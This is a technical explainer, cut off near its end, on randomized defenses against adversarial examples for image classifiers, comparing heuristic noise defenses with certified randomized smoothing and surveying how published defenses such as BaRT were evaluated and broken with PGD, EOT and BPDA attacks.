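# Randomized defenses against adversarial examples: heuristic noise and certified randomized smoothing

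## What a noise defense can claim: attacks survived or a proven radius

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Usually it is a photograph that an image classifier mislabels because of a change too faint for a person to notice. Some defenses add random noise to the input, or randomly transform it, before the model classifies it. Some of these, called heuristic randomized defenses, are supported only by a record of attacks that failed against them. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent class. Its code can look almost the same as that of a heuristic defense, but it comes with a proof that no change within a stated distance can alter the prediction.

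*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines x′ as an adversarial example for a model f at the input x when d(x, x′) ≤ r and f(x′) ≠ f(x), where d is some distance and r a small limit on it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) compares f(x′) with the true label instead. The definitions differ on inputs that the model already gets wrong, where a prediction can be stable but incorrect. Robustness figures therefore normally count an input only if the model also classifies it correctly when unperturbed. The share of test inputs that meet this condition is the clean accuracy.

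Most papers measure the size of an attack's change to an image by one of two distances. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by all 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8. A common ℓ∞ limit is 0.031, which allows every pixel to change by about 8 levels at once. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures with 3,072 input values each, a change of 0.031 to every value has an ℓ2 length of 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.7. Showing that a defense holds up to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 is therefore little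 evidence that it holds up to an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031. Some papers instead report the root-mean-square change per value, which on CIFAR-10 is about 55 times smaller than the ℓ2 length of the same change.

A threat model specifies how distance is measured, how far the attacker may move the image, and what he knows. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of the defense, and evaluators assume this attacker because they want the worst case. For randomized defenses, Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the draws. He may know, for example, that the defender will add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every pixel value, but he must commit to his image before the defender draws the noise. He can still draw his own noise and average over it, which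 is the idea behind expectation over transformation, the main attack on such defenses.

### One draw, a finite vote and the ideal classifier

"The randomized classifier" can mean three different things, and a robustness figure for one may not hold for another. Let f be the base classifier, the ordinary model that labels a single noisy image, and let z be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (the noise level) in each input value.

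The simplest defense draws z once and returns f(x + z). Its answer is random, and the same image submitted twice can get two labels. A voting defense draws n noises, labels all n copies and returns the most frequent class. Its answer is random as well, only less so. The smoothed classifier is what the vote would converge to with unlimited draws:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + z) = c) is largest.

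The classifier g is deterministic because the probability is a fixed number for each class and image, although nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network.

Suppose the base classifier gives the right label on 60% of noisy copies of an image and a single wrong label on the other 40%. The smoothed classifier is then right, but a single draw is wrong 40% of the time. A vote over 100 draws fails to produce a majority for the right label about 3% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 draws almost never fails. If the split is 51 to 49, the smoothed classifier is still right, but a vote over 100 draws is not much better than a coin toss. A careful voting procedure abstains, returning no prediction, when the vote is too close.

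An attacker may also exploit the gap between the finite vote and g. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change within the certified radius may pull the winning class down to just over half of the vote. The proof about g still holds, but the user gets an abstention instead of an answer.

Measured accuracy can rise or fall when an evaluator combines many noise draws per prediction instead of using one. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) attacked a noisy CIFAR-10 network using either a single draw per prediction or 50 draws combined. The 50 draws gave about 8 points more accuracy under weaker attacks, but less accuracy than a single draw under the strongest ones. They conjecture that most draws are wrong under the strongest attacks, so combining them produces a wrong answer, while a single draw is sometimes right by chance. This is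 plausible, but being right by chance offers little protection. If 30% of draws on an attacked image are correct, the one-draw defense scores 0.3 on it and the vote scores 0, but an attacker who may submit the image three times has a 97% chance of getting at least one wrong answer from the one-draw defense.

A one-draw defense can give different answers for the same input, so "the prediction does not change" is not a clear definition of robustness for it. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) therefore defines robustness through a divergence between the probability distributions of the outputs at x and at x′. A bound on this divergence limits how much the output probabilities can change, but it does not guarantee any particular answer.

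Liu and colleagues add up the probability scores that the network gives each class instead of counting labels, and the two rules can disagree. With two classes, if class A scores 0.51 on six noisy copies and 0.05 on the other four, A wins the vote by six to four but loses on average score, 0.326 to 0.674. A certificate for the vote does not apply to the average without a further argument.

### An upper bound from attacks, a lower bound from proofs

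Ideally, we would know a classifier's robust accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and would still label correctly after any change within r. Nobody can try every change, so an attack such as projected gradient descent (repeated small steps that raise the model's loss while staying within the allowed distance) searches for one that causes an error. If the attack finds one, the input is not robust. If it finds none, either no such change exists or the search was poor, and we can't tell which from the result. Athalye and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry in which one successful attack is enough to refute a defense, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

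Attacked accuracy, the accuracy left after a particular attack, is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certificates err on the other side. A certificate is a proof for one input that the prediction is constant within a stated distance, the certified radius, and a method may fail to find a proof for an input that is in fact robust. Certified accuracy at r, the share of test inputs classified correctly with a certified radius of at least r, is thus a lower bound. In short:

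certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

An invented test set of 1,000 images shows how this works at some fixed radius.

| Images | Label on the unmodified image | Attack within the radius | Certificate for the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | wrong | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| 270 | right | succeeds | none |
| 140 | right | fails | none |
| 410 | right | fails | issued |

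Clean accuracy is 82%, attacked accuracy is 55% and certified accuracy is 41%. The true robust accuracy lies between 41% and 55%, and the 140 images in the third row account for all of the uncertainty. Both bounds can tighten without any change to the classifier. If a better attack breaks 60 of those images, the upper bound drops to 49%. If a sharper theorem or more noise samples per image then certifies 30 of the remaining 80, the lower bound rises to 44%.

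The inequality holds only if all the numbers are for the same classifier, test images, distance and radius. Accuracy under attacks on a single noise draw is not an upper bound on the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy, and certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is not a lower bound on accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack unless one converts between the distances. The table has no row for images with both a successful attack and a certificate. If such an image turns up, the most likely causes are a bug, a mismatch like those above or, with smoothing, a false certificate. Smoothing certificates are based on sampling, so each can be false with a probability of up to α, which the user sets. At α = 0.001, certifying 1,000 images yields at most one false certificate on average, so the 41% could be too high by roughly 0.1 percentage points.

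### From a voting trick to a theorem

Voting over noisy copies began as a heuristic. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) took adversarial versions of a zero from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and sampled 10,000 random points from a small hypercube around each. For most of these images, the majority of the sampled points were still classified as 0, because the attacks had pushed the image only just across the decision boundary. Cao and Gong therefore classified each input by a majority vote over points sampled uniformly from a hypercube around it. They made the hypercube as large as they could without losing accuracy on unmodified validation images. Targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks, the strongest at the time, succeeded on every image against the plain network, but on fewer than 20% of MNIST images and fewer than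 7% of CIFAR-10 images against the vote. Cao and Gong also tested their defense against larger perturbations, and doubling the size raised the success rate on MNIST to 64%.

A year later, He, Li and Song (2018) designed an attack against the vote in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*. It searches for one small change that fools 20 copies of the classifier at once. One copy is the plain classifier, and the other 19 shift the input in fixed, mutually orthogonal random directions. An image that fools all 20 tends to lie well inside the wrong region, so most random points around it get the wrong label too. They tested the attack on 100 images from each dataset, with a vote over 100 samples. The vote's accuracy was 95% on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10 against ordinary low-confidence Carlini–Wagner examples, but only 1% and 5% against the new attack. The average change on CIFAR-10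 had an ℓ2 length of only about 0.25. The test sets are small, and the attack minimized the change instead of keeping to a fixed radius, so 1% is not a robust accuracy at any particular r. But sampling error cannot explain a fall from 95% to 1%, so the earlier figure, though a correct upper bound on robust accuracy, was nearly useless.

Liu and colleagues went further than Cao and Gong by adding Gaussian noise before every convolution layer, during both training and prediction, and by adapting the Carlini–Wagner attack to the randomness before testing against it. At a moderate attack strength on CIFAR-10, their network kept 86% accuracy, compared with 48% for the best competing defense and 9% for the undefended network. At the strongest setting in the same comparison, it kept 35%. They gave reasons to expect robustness but no bound on what another attack might do.

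The first guarantee came from privacy research. Differential privacy is a way of randomizing a computation on a database so that changing one record can hardly change the distribution of the results. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Suitably scaled noise then ensures, for any two images x and x′ within the allowed distance and any set S of outputs, that

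P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x′) ∈ S) + δ,

where A is the noisy network and ε and δ are small numbers that depend on the noise. The expected score of each class obeys the same inequality. An attacker can therefore lower the leading class only so far and raise its rivals only so far, and the prediction is safe whenever the leader's expected score exceeds e^(2ε) times the runner-up's plus (1 + e^ε)δ. Take ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 as an invented case. A leader at 0.80 with a rival at 0.20 passes, since the threshold is about 0.68. A leader at 0.75 with a rival at 0.25 would need 0.81 and gets no certificate, though it may well be robust. Crucially, the argument makes no assumption about the network behind the noise, and this allowed Lecuyer and colleagues to certify a large network on ImageNet, a set of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, which earlier certified defenses could not handle.

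Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, got larger radii from the same kind of noise. They used the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Moving the input shifts the Gaussian distribution around it, and the divergence between the old and new distributions grows with the squared distance moved, divided by σ². They used the shares of the two leading classes to compute the smallest divergence that could change the winner, so any input change too small to produce that divergence leaves the prediction the same.

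Cohen and colleagues then gave the method its present name and proved a tight ℓ2 radius, the largest that anyone can certify from the vote shares alone. Their ImageNet classifier reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. Even without running an attack, we therefore know that its robust accuracy at that radius is between 49% and 67%. They certified only 500 test images, so an estimate for ImageNet as a whole has a standard error of about two points.

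### What a heuristic has to add

Four things separate a certified defense from a noise heuristic.

1. The noise has a known distribution. The proof compares the noisy copies of x with the noisy copies of x′, and it cannot do so if the noise depends on the input in some way that nobody has described.
2. The prediction is a vote, or an average covered by its own proof. A single draw can return any class that has a nonzero probability.
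3. A theorem turns the vote shares into a radius, for a named distance.
4. The estimate of the vote shares is statistically valid. If all 100 of 100 noisy copies get the same label, the raw share is 100%, and Cohen and colleagues' formula would give an infinite radius. The defensible figure at α = 0.001 is a share of at least 93%. As Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, explains, a false certificate arises when the procedure overestimates the leading share, and α limits how often that happens over repeated runs. It is not the probability that a certificate already in hand is false.

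Cao and Gong used the vote but gave no theorem or confidence bound. Researchers have since proved guarantees for uniform noise from a hypercube, but these are for ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. Cao and Gong also cut their hypercube off at the limits of the valid pixel range. Near those limits the shape of the noise depends on the image, so a theorem for plain uniform noise does not directly apply.

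The network of Liu and colleagues is closer to qualifying. Its first noise layer adds Gaussian noise directly to the input, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows the base classifier itself to be random, so the noise in the deeper layers doesn't prevent certification. Someone could count the network's predicted labels instead of adding its scores, put a confidence bound on the count, and issue certificates. The attack results can't tell us how large the certified radii would be.

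## Testing a randomized defense that has no certificate

An attack on a randomized defense can fail merely because the noise disrupted the attacker's search for an adversarial example. Testing a defense that has no certificate mostly means ruling this out, and several published defenses failed when tested this way.

### The attack: PGD with averaged gradients

Each step of projected gradient descent (PGD) moves every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. In a randomized defense the gradient changes with every draw, so expectation over transformation (EOT) averages it over m draws before each step. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, write the ℓ∞ version of the step essentially as

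x_(i+1) = Π( x_i + η · sign( (1/m) · Σ_j ∇L(f(t(x_i; θ_j)), y) ) ).

Here t(x; θ_j) is the image after the defense's random transformation with draw θ_j, f is the base classifier, L is the loss, y is the true label and η is the step size. The sum runs over m draws, and Π clips each pixel value to the allowed range. An attack with k steps computes k × m gradients. Setting m = 1 gives plain PGD, with one fresh draw at each step.

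Averaging matters because the step uses only the gradient's sign. Suppose the gradient at some pixel varies from draw to draw like a normal distribution and has the right sign 60% of the time. Averaging over 10 draws raises this to 79%, and averaging over 30 raises it to 92%.

### The procedure in order

1. **State the threat model.** Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask for the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, including what he knows about the randomness. Fresh noise is a legitimate secret, but a single random vector that the defender adds to every output is not, because an attacker can recover it by comparing the output he sees with the output he expected.
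2. **Fix the randomness and attack.** With one fixed draw, the defense is an ordinary deterministic network, and the attack should succeed. If it doesn't, something other than randomness is blocking the gradient, and averaging over draws won't help.
3. **Restore the randomness and tune plain PGD.** Keep m = 1 and try several step sizes and numbers of steps.
4. **Add EOT.** Compare it with plain PGD at the same total number of gradients, or a gain from extra computation will look like a gain from averaging.
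5. **Raise the steps and the draws until attacked accuracy stops falling.** Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not rise.
6. **Report the success criterion.** Give it together with k, m, η and the number of test images, and score the finished images on draws that the attack did not use.

Some quick checks can expose a broken attack at any stage. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, a larger distance limit does not raise the success rate, or an attack with no distance limit succeeds less than 100% of the time. Another sign is that random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. The comparison with a black-box attack is less informative for a randomized defense because, according to Carlini and colleagues,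 randomized models are the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail. Such a failure is therefore weak evidence of robustness. They also warn that a defense could satisfy every item on their checklist and still be completely ineffective.

### Three defenses that fell in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, breaking six completely and one partially. Three of the broken defenses use randomness, and the original evaluation of each had left out something specific.

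Xie and colleagues rescaled each image from 299 × 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then padded it with zeros to 331 × 331 at a random position. They attacked the undefended network, the defense with a single fixed pattern, and the defense with a small set of fixed patterns. Their strongest attack overfitted to its fixed patterns and left 32.8% accuracy on images that the network had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over a larger choice of patterns as "computationally impossible", but there are only about 12,500 combinations of size and position, and a few dozen random ones per step give a usable average gradient. Athalye and colleagues drew fresh patterns during the attack and reduced accuracy to 0.0% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031.

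Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of the values inside the network to zero at prediction time. Dhillon and colleagues, who proposed it, tested it only with attacks that take one step along one gradient. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged the gradient over 10 random draws at each. They also had to repair the gradient, which exploded because the defense divides by numbers very close to zero, the kind of fault that step 2 of the procedure is meant to catch. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

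Guo and colleagues tried five transformations on ImageNet: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, dropping random pixels and smoothly restoring them, and rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. The best kept over 60% accuracy. They had not managed a successful white-box attack, which they attributed to the attacker not knowing the random draws.

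JPEG compression presents an obstacle besides randomness, because it rounds numbers and the gradient of a rounding operation is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get around this. The attacker runs the real transformation when computing the prediction, but substitutes a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Since a compressed picture looks much like the original, the attacker can often use a function that returns its input unchanged. With BPDA and EOT, accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest of the five defenses, at the smallest perturbation size Guo and colleagues had considered.

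### Five defenses that also fall without EOT

After 2018, EOT became the standard tool for attacking randomized defenses, and evaluators generally assumed that they needed it. Gao and colleagues tested this assumption on five published attacks from Athalye and colleagues and from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They turned EOT off by setting m = 1 and otherwise changed only the number and size of the steps.

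| Defense | With EOT: steps × draws | Success | Without EOT: steps | Step size, compared with the EOT attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations (Guo) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 100 times smaller | 99.0% |
| Resizing and padding (Xie) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | same | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (Dhillon) | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | same | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all layers (Xiao) | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | about 25 times smaller | 98.4% |
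| Statistical detector (Roth) | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | half | 96.1% |

Neither stochastic activation pruning nor resizing and padding required the attack to take more or smaller steps. An attack broke resizing and padding with 200 gradients instead of 30,000. Using a new random pattern at each step was therefore decisive against that defense. Plain PGD does this automatically, whereas the original attack used a fixed set of patterns.

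Gao and colleagues explain that an iterative attack already averages over the noise, because each step uses a new draw and the steps add up. The step size determines how well it averages. Suppose a pixel may move by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, and each draw gives the right sign 60% of the time, wherever the pixel is. With steps of 2 levels, a net four steps take the pixel to its limit, and further steps in that direction have no effect. Its position soon depends only on the last few dozen draws, and in the long run it is on the wrong side of its starting value about 11% of the time. With steps of 0.1 levels, reaching the limit takes a net 80 steps, so the position reflects hundreds of draws. After 1,000 such steps, the pixel is almost never on the wrong side.

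The number of draws an attack needs at each step thus depends on how random the defense is. Gao and colleagues first attacked a defense that rotates the image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. With a budget of 50 gradients, 10 steps of 5 draws and 50 steps of one draw both had a 100% success rate, or 99.0% in targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong class. They then ran targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers with Gaussian noise. At σ = 0.25, plain PGD performed well if it ran for more steps. At σ = 0.50, averaging gradients over several draws began to help: 100 steps of 10 draws succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw.

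They recommend tuning the standard attack before building a more elaborate one, since success with a simple attack shows that even a weak attacker can defeat the defense. That is a good reason to put step 3 before step 4, but it doesn't justify stopping at step 3 when plain PGD fails, and they acknowledge that their ablation does not invalidate EOT.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

The best-known attempt to build a defense with too much randomness for EOT is BaRT, introduced in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019). BaRT has 25 transformations, including blurring, swirling, added noise, colour shifts and JPEG compression. For each prediction, it applies up to ten of them, chosen at random, in random order and with random settings. The team could defeat each transformation individually, but hoped that no single change to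 an image would still fool the classifier after a random combination of them.

NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* reports that, with ten transformations, accuracy on ImageNet was 65% on clean images and 36% under attack. The comparison network, which had been through adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), kept 1.5% under attack, so the paper claims a 24-fold improvement. The ratio is so large mainly because the comparison network had almost no robustness left. BaRT also lowered clean accuracy by 11 percentage points relative to the plain version of the same network.

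This evaluation was more serious than those of 2018. The attack combined PGD, EOT with 40 draws per gradient, and BPDA with a small neural network trained to imitate each transformation. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that it included no black-box attack. NVIDIA also counts the attacker's computing time in the defense's favour, since running all the attacks took almost a year of machine time. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected this kind of argument, because a classifier does not become more robust when an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

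Three years later, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested how the choice of gradient affects an attack on BaRT. They rebuilt the defense because the BaRT team could not release its code or weights, and trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They then ran the same 40-step PGD attack, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, using different gradients. The table gives the remaining accuracy for each.

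| Gradient through the transformations | Nearly complete BaRT | Only its differentiable transformations |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Mostly trained imitation networks (BPDA) | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Pretend that they do nothing | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact wherever an exact gradient exists | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The imitation networks, the most elaborate option, produced the weakest attack. Each of their output pixels can depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, but cropping and rescaling a 224-pixel image moves its contents much further than that. The networks had also learned from untransformed images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already altered. With ten transformations in a row, one bad approximation can ruin the whole gradient. A poor substitute function therefore weakens BPDA, and an evaluator should use the exact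 gradient wherever one exists. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that new defenses of this type use only differentiable transformations, so that others can test them properly.

The 25.2% is an upper bound from a short attack, on a reconstruction and an easier dataset, so it can't be compared directly with the original 36%. It does show that the original evaluation method overestimates robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defense of this type they could, using 33 differentiable transformations and an automated search for the best settings, and developed a better attack on it. The often-quoted fall from 70.8% to 6.3% is for this defense, not BaRT itself.

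Their measurements show a weakness in step 5. With 10 draws per step, the usual EOT attack left 82.3% accuracy after 50 steps, 73.4% after 200 and 71.7% after 800. More draws didn't help either. At 200 steps, attacks with 5, 10 and 20 draws left 74.8%, 74.5% and 76.1%. An evaluator who watched these curves flatten would have reported a robust accuracy of about 71%, when the true figure was at most 6.3%. A flat curve means that this particular attack won't improve further. The better attack needed more than 1,000 steps before its curve began to flatten.

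Most of the improvement came from making the gradient less noisy. The usual attack draws a new order of transformations for every sample. Using the same order for all samples within a step, and changing it only between steps, was enough to lower accuracy from 70.8% to 51.4%. Sitawarin and colleagues also changed what the attack maximizes. The defense averages the network's outputs over many draws before picking a class, but the usual attack computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. Their attack instead averages the raw class scores, then maximizes the gap between the highest-scoring wrong class and the right one. They also gave more weight to the part of the gradient that passes through the network's shortcut connections, and used a form of momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. Without momentum, the attack lowered accuracy only to 51%. With momentum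 but the old loss, it lowered accuracy to 23%.

Theory gives a reason to expect this. For a smooth, convex problem, the error of gradient descent after T steps shrinks like 1/T + s/√T, where s measures the spread of the gradient estimates. When the second term dominates, halving s reduces the error as much as taking four times as many steps. Attacking a neural network is not a convex problem, but among the losses that Sitawarin and colleagues compared, those with less variable gradients gave stronger attacks.

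The BaRT team compared the directions of successive PGD steps and found that, with ten transformations, the steps were nearly at right angles to one another. They took this as evidence that no single change to the image could fool all the combinations of transformations. Gradient estimates that consist mostly of noise would produce the same pattern, and the 2022 results make noise the more plausible explanation.

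The result was less extreme on CIFAR-10. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the tuned defense had 29.9% accuracy under the new attack, compared with 33.8% under the usual attack. Two adversarially trained networks without randomness had 45% and 47% accuracy in the same comparison. On Imagenette, the same two training methods had 37% and 33% accuracy.

### What counts as a successful attack

Evaluators also disagree about how to score a finished adversarial example when the defense gives it different labels on different draws. Athalye and colleagues sometimes required ten errors in ten tries, the strictest rule for an attacker. Under that rule, accuracy still fell to 0.0% for resizing and padding, but was "below 10%" rather than 0% for stochastic activation pruning. Gao and colleagues counted a wrong majority vote over 500 predictions. Sitawarin and colleagues scored each image on ten separate runs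 of the defense and averaged the accuracy. They note that counting a single error among several tries may be more realistic in some settings but would require a quite different attack.

The choice of rule can matter more than the attack. The table shows how often an image counts as broken under each rule, depending on how often a single prediction is wrong. The figures are for independent predictions and only one possible wrong label.

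| Error rate of one prediction | At least one error in ten | Ten errors in ten | Wrong majority of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost never | almost never |
| 40% | 99% | 0.01% | almost never |
| 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% | almost always |
| 95% | 100% | 60% | 100% |

An evaluator should judge whether an attack succeeds by a rule that matches how the defense will run. If the system makes one prediction per submission and an attacker can resubmit the image, a single error is enough. If the system takes a vote over several predictions, the attack succeeds when the vote is wrong. Requiring all ten of ten predictions to be wrong would greatly overstate the robustness of a voting defense, because an image with a 60% error rate defeats the vote almost every time but would nearly always count as safe.

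For a voting or averaging defense, the number of draws used for scoring also matters. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes a defense that runs each image through a long series of noisy updates, argues that evaluators should judge such a defense by its expected output, and that an attacker should use enough draws to estimate that output accurately before claiming success. According to the paper, evaluations typically used either a single draw or the 10 to 30 that the attack itself used. The objection is sound, because if the right class wins 60% of draws, a vote over 10 draws still goes to the wrong class about 17% of the time. An attacker who checks 25 such images and keeps the first that fails has a 99% chance of finding one, although a vote over enough draws would classify all 25 correctly.

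AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks for benchmarking deterministic defenses, can overestimate the robustness of a randomized defense because it usually stops work on an image at the first misclassification. That misclassification may come from one unlucky draw, and the model often classifies the same image correctly on the next. Sitawarin and colleagues ran AutoAttack with 10 draws per gradient against their tuned Imagenette defense, and accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 70.8% under ordinary PGD with EOT and 6.3% under their own attack. Even when they counted an image as broken after a single misclassification, accuracy was 77.3%. AutoAttack's "random" mode, which uses two attacks and 20 draws per gradient, left accuracy at 88.6%, barely below the clean accuracy of 89.0%.

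## Checking whether the noise adds robustness or only errors

A randomized defense can score well even against an attack that handles the randomness correctly, because noise causes errors and some ways of counting treat those errors as robustness. Gao and colleagues explain this by a trade-off between robustness and invariance. A classifier F is invariant to a random transformation t if F(t(x; θ)) = F(x) for every image x and every draw θ. If this holds exactly, the defended classifier gives the same answers as the undefended one, on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images, so the defense does nothing. Otherwise, the transformation changes some predictions, and many of these changes are errors on ordinary images. Defenders usually recover the lost accuracy by training the model on transformed images, but this makes the model more invariant to the transformation.

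### A worked example with one-dimensional inputs

Gao and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an input x that is a single number. The two classes, y = −1 and y = +1, are equally common, and x has a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1. The best undefended classifier returns the sign of x. It is correct with probability Φ(1) = 84.1%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If an attacker can move x by 0.5, this probability falls to Φ(0.5) = 69.1%.

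The defense adds noise with mean 1 and, in this calculation, standard deviation 1. The noisy input then has variance 2, with mean 2 for class +1 and mean 0 for class −1. A classifier that still returns the sign of its input correctly classifies Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% of class +1 but only 50% of class −1. Under attack, its accuracy falls to 85.6% and 36.2%, respectively. Refitting the classifier moves its boundary from 0 to 1, halfway between the two means. Its accuracy is then Φ(1/√2) = 76.0%, or Φ(0.5/√2) = 63.8% under attack. If the refitted classifier takes a majority vote over many draws, the noise cancels and the classifier becomes equivalent to the undefended one.

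| Classifier | Right without an attack | Right under attack, share of all inputs | Right under attack, share of inputs right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, no refitting | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, refitted | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, refitted, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The third column shows that noise made the classifier worse under attack, and that refitting and voting repaired it. The last column suggests the opposite, that noise improved robustness and that refitting and voting removed the improvement. This is because it leaves out every input that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, so these errors shrink the denominator instead of counting against the defense. For example, a classifier that always returns +1 scores 100% in the last column and 50% in the other two. An attack success rate computed only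 on correctly classified images has the same fault, so an evaluator should also report the share of all test inputs that the classifier gets right under attack.

Even the last column overstates the robustness of the noisy classifiers, because Gao and colleagues' formulas use the same draw before and after the attack. If the defense draws fresh noise for the attacked input, the two noisy classifiers stay right on only 75.3% and 72.2% of the inputs they first got right, compared with 82.2% for the undefended classifier. The fresh draw alone causes much of this loss. When the noise is redrawn, the refitted classifier mislabels about 17% of the inputs it first got right, even without an attack.

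Gao and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the robustness provided by the defense strictly decreases as invariance increases. However, the setting is special because the boundary is a single point and the noise is symmetric around its mean, so the vote reproduces the undefended classifier exactly. Around the curved boundary of a neural network, a vote can give a different classifier, which may be more robust. The theorem is therefore not an argument against randomized smoothing, which Gao and colleagues list among the settings where noise remains useful. They also suggest that future defenses could try to be invariant on ordinary inputs but not on adversarial ones.

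### Fine-tuning on the defense's own transformations

Gao and colleagues looked for the trade-off in real networks by putting up to six of BaRT's random transformations in front of an Imagenette classifier that had 96.9% accuracy without them. They attacked the classifier before, during and after fine-tuning it on transformed images, limiting perturbations to 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy to more than 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

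They repeated the experiment using Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.5. Before fine-tuning, targeted attacks almost never worked at σ = 0.3 or above. After fine-tuning, the attacks worked much more often, although the defense still had some effect.

The choice of denominator can't fully explain the BaRT result. If the attack succeeds on nearly every image that the fine-tuned network classifies correctly, almost no images are still classified correctly under attack, whereas some were before fine-tuning. The original network may have been more robust, or its predictions may have varied so much that the attack couldn't find a useful direction. Either way, only the fine-tuned version is accurate enough to deploy, and it has almost no robustness. A defender who reports high clean accuracy from a fine-tuned model and high attacked accuracy from the original is combining results from two different classifiers.

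### Repeated attempts

Random predictions also let an attacker try again. If a defense mislabels an image with probability p on each attempt, n independent attempts produce at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With an error rate of 1%, the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding within 69 attempts and a 95% chance within about 300. Voting lowers the error rate but not to zero. If 40% of single draws give the same wrong label, a vote over 100 draws still returns that label about 1.7% of the time, not counting ties, so the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 82%. With 1,000 draws per vote, resubmitting gains the attacker almost nothing.

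The formula applies to one image at a time, so the average error rate isn't enough to predict how often repeated attempts will succeed. Suppose a defense gets 10% of its predictions wrong. If every image has a 10% error rate, ten attempts will produce at least one error on about 65% of images. If a tenth of the images always produce errors and the rest never do, ten attempts will produce errors on only 10% of images.

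Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They measured it on CIFAR-10 with a smoothing classifier. For each test image, they classified 100,000 noisy copies, split the labels randomly into groups of n and treated the most common label in each group as one prediction. With n = 100, this gives 1,000 predictions per image, enough for a good estimate of p. They compared this classifier with a deterministic version that uses the same n noise patterns every time, so resubmitting an image doesn't change the prediction.

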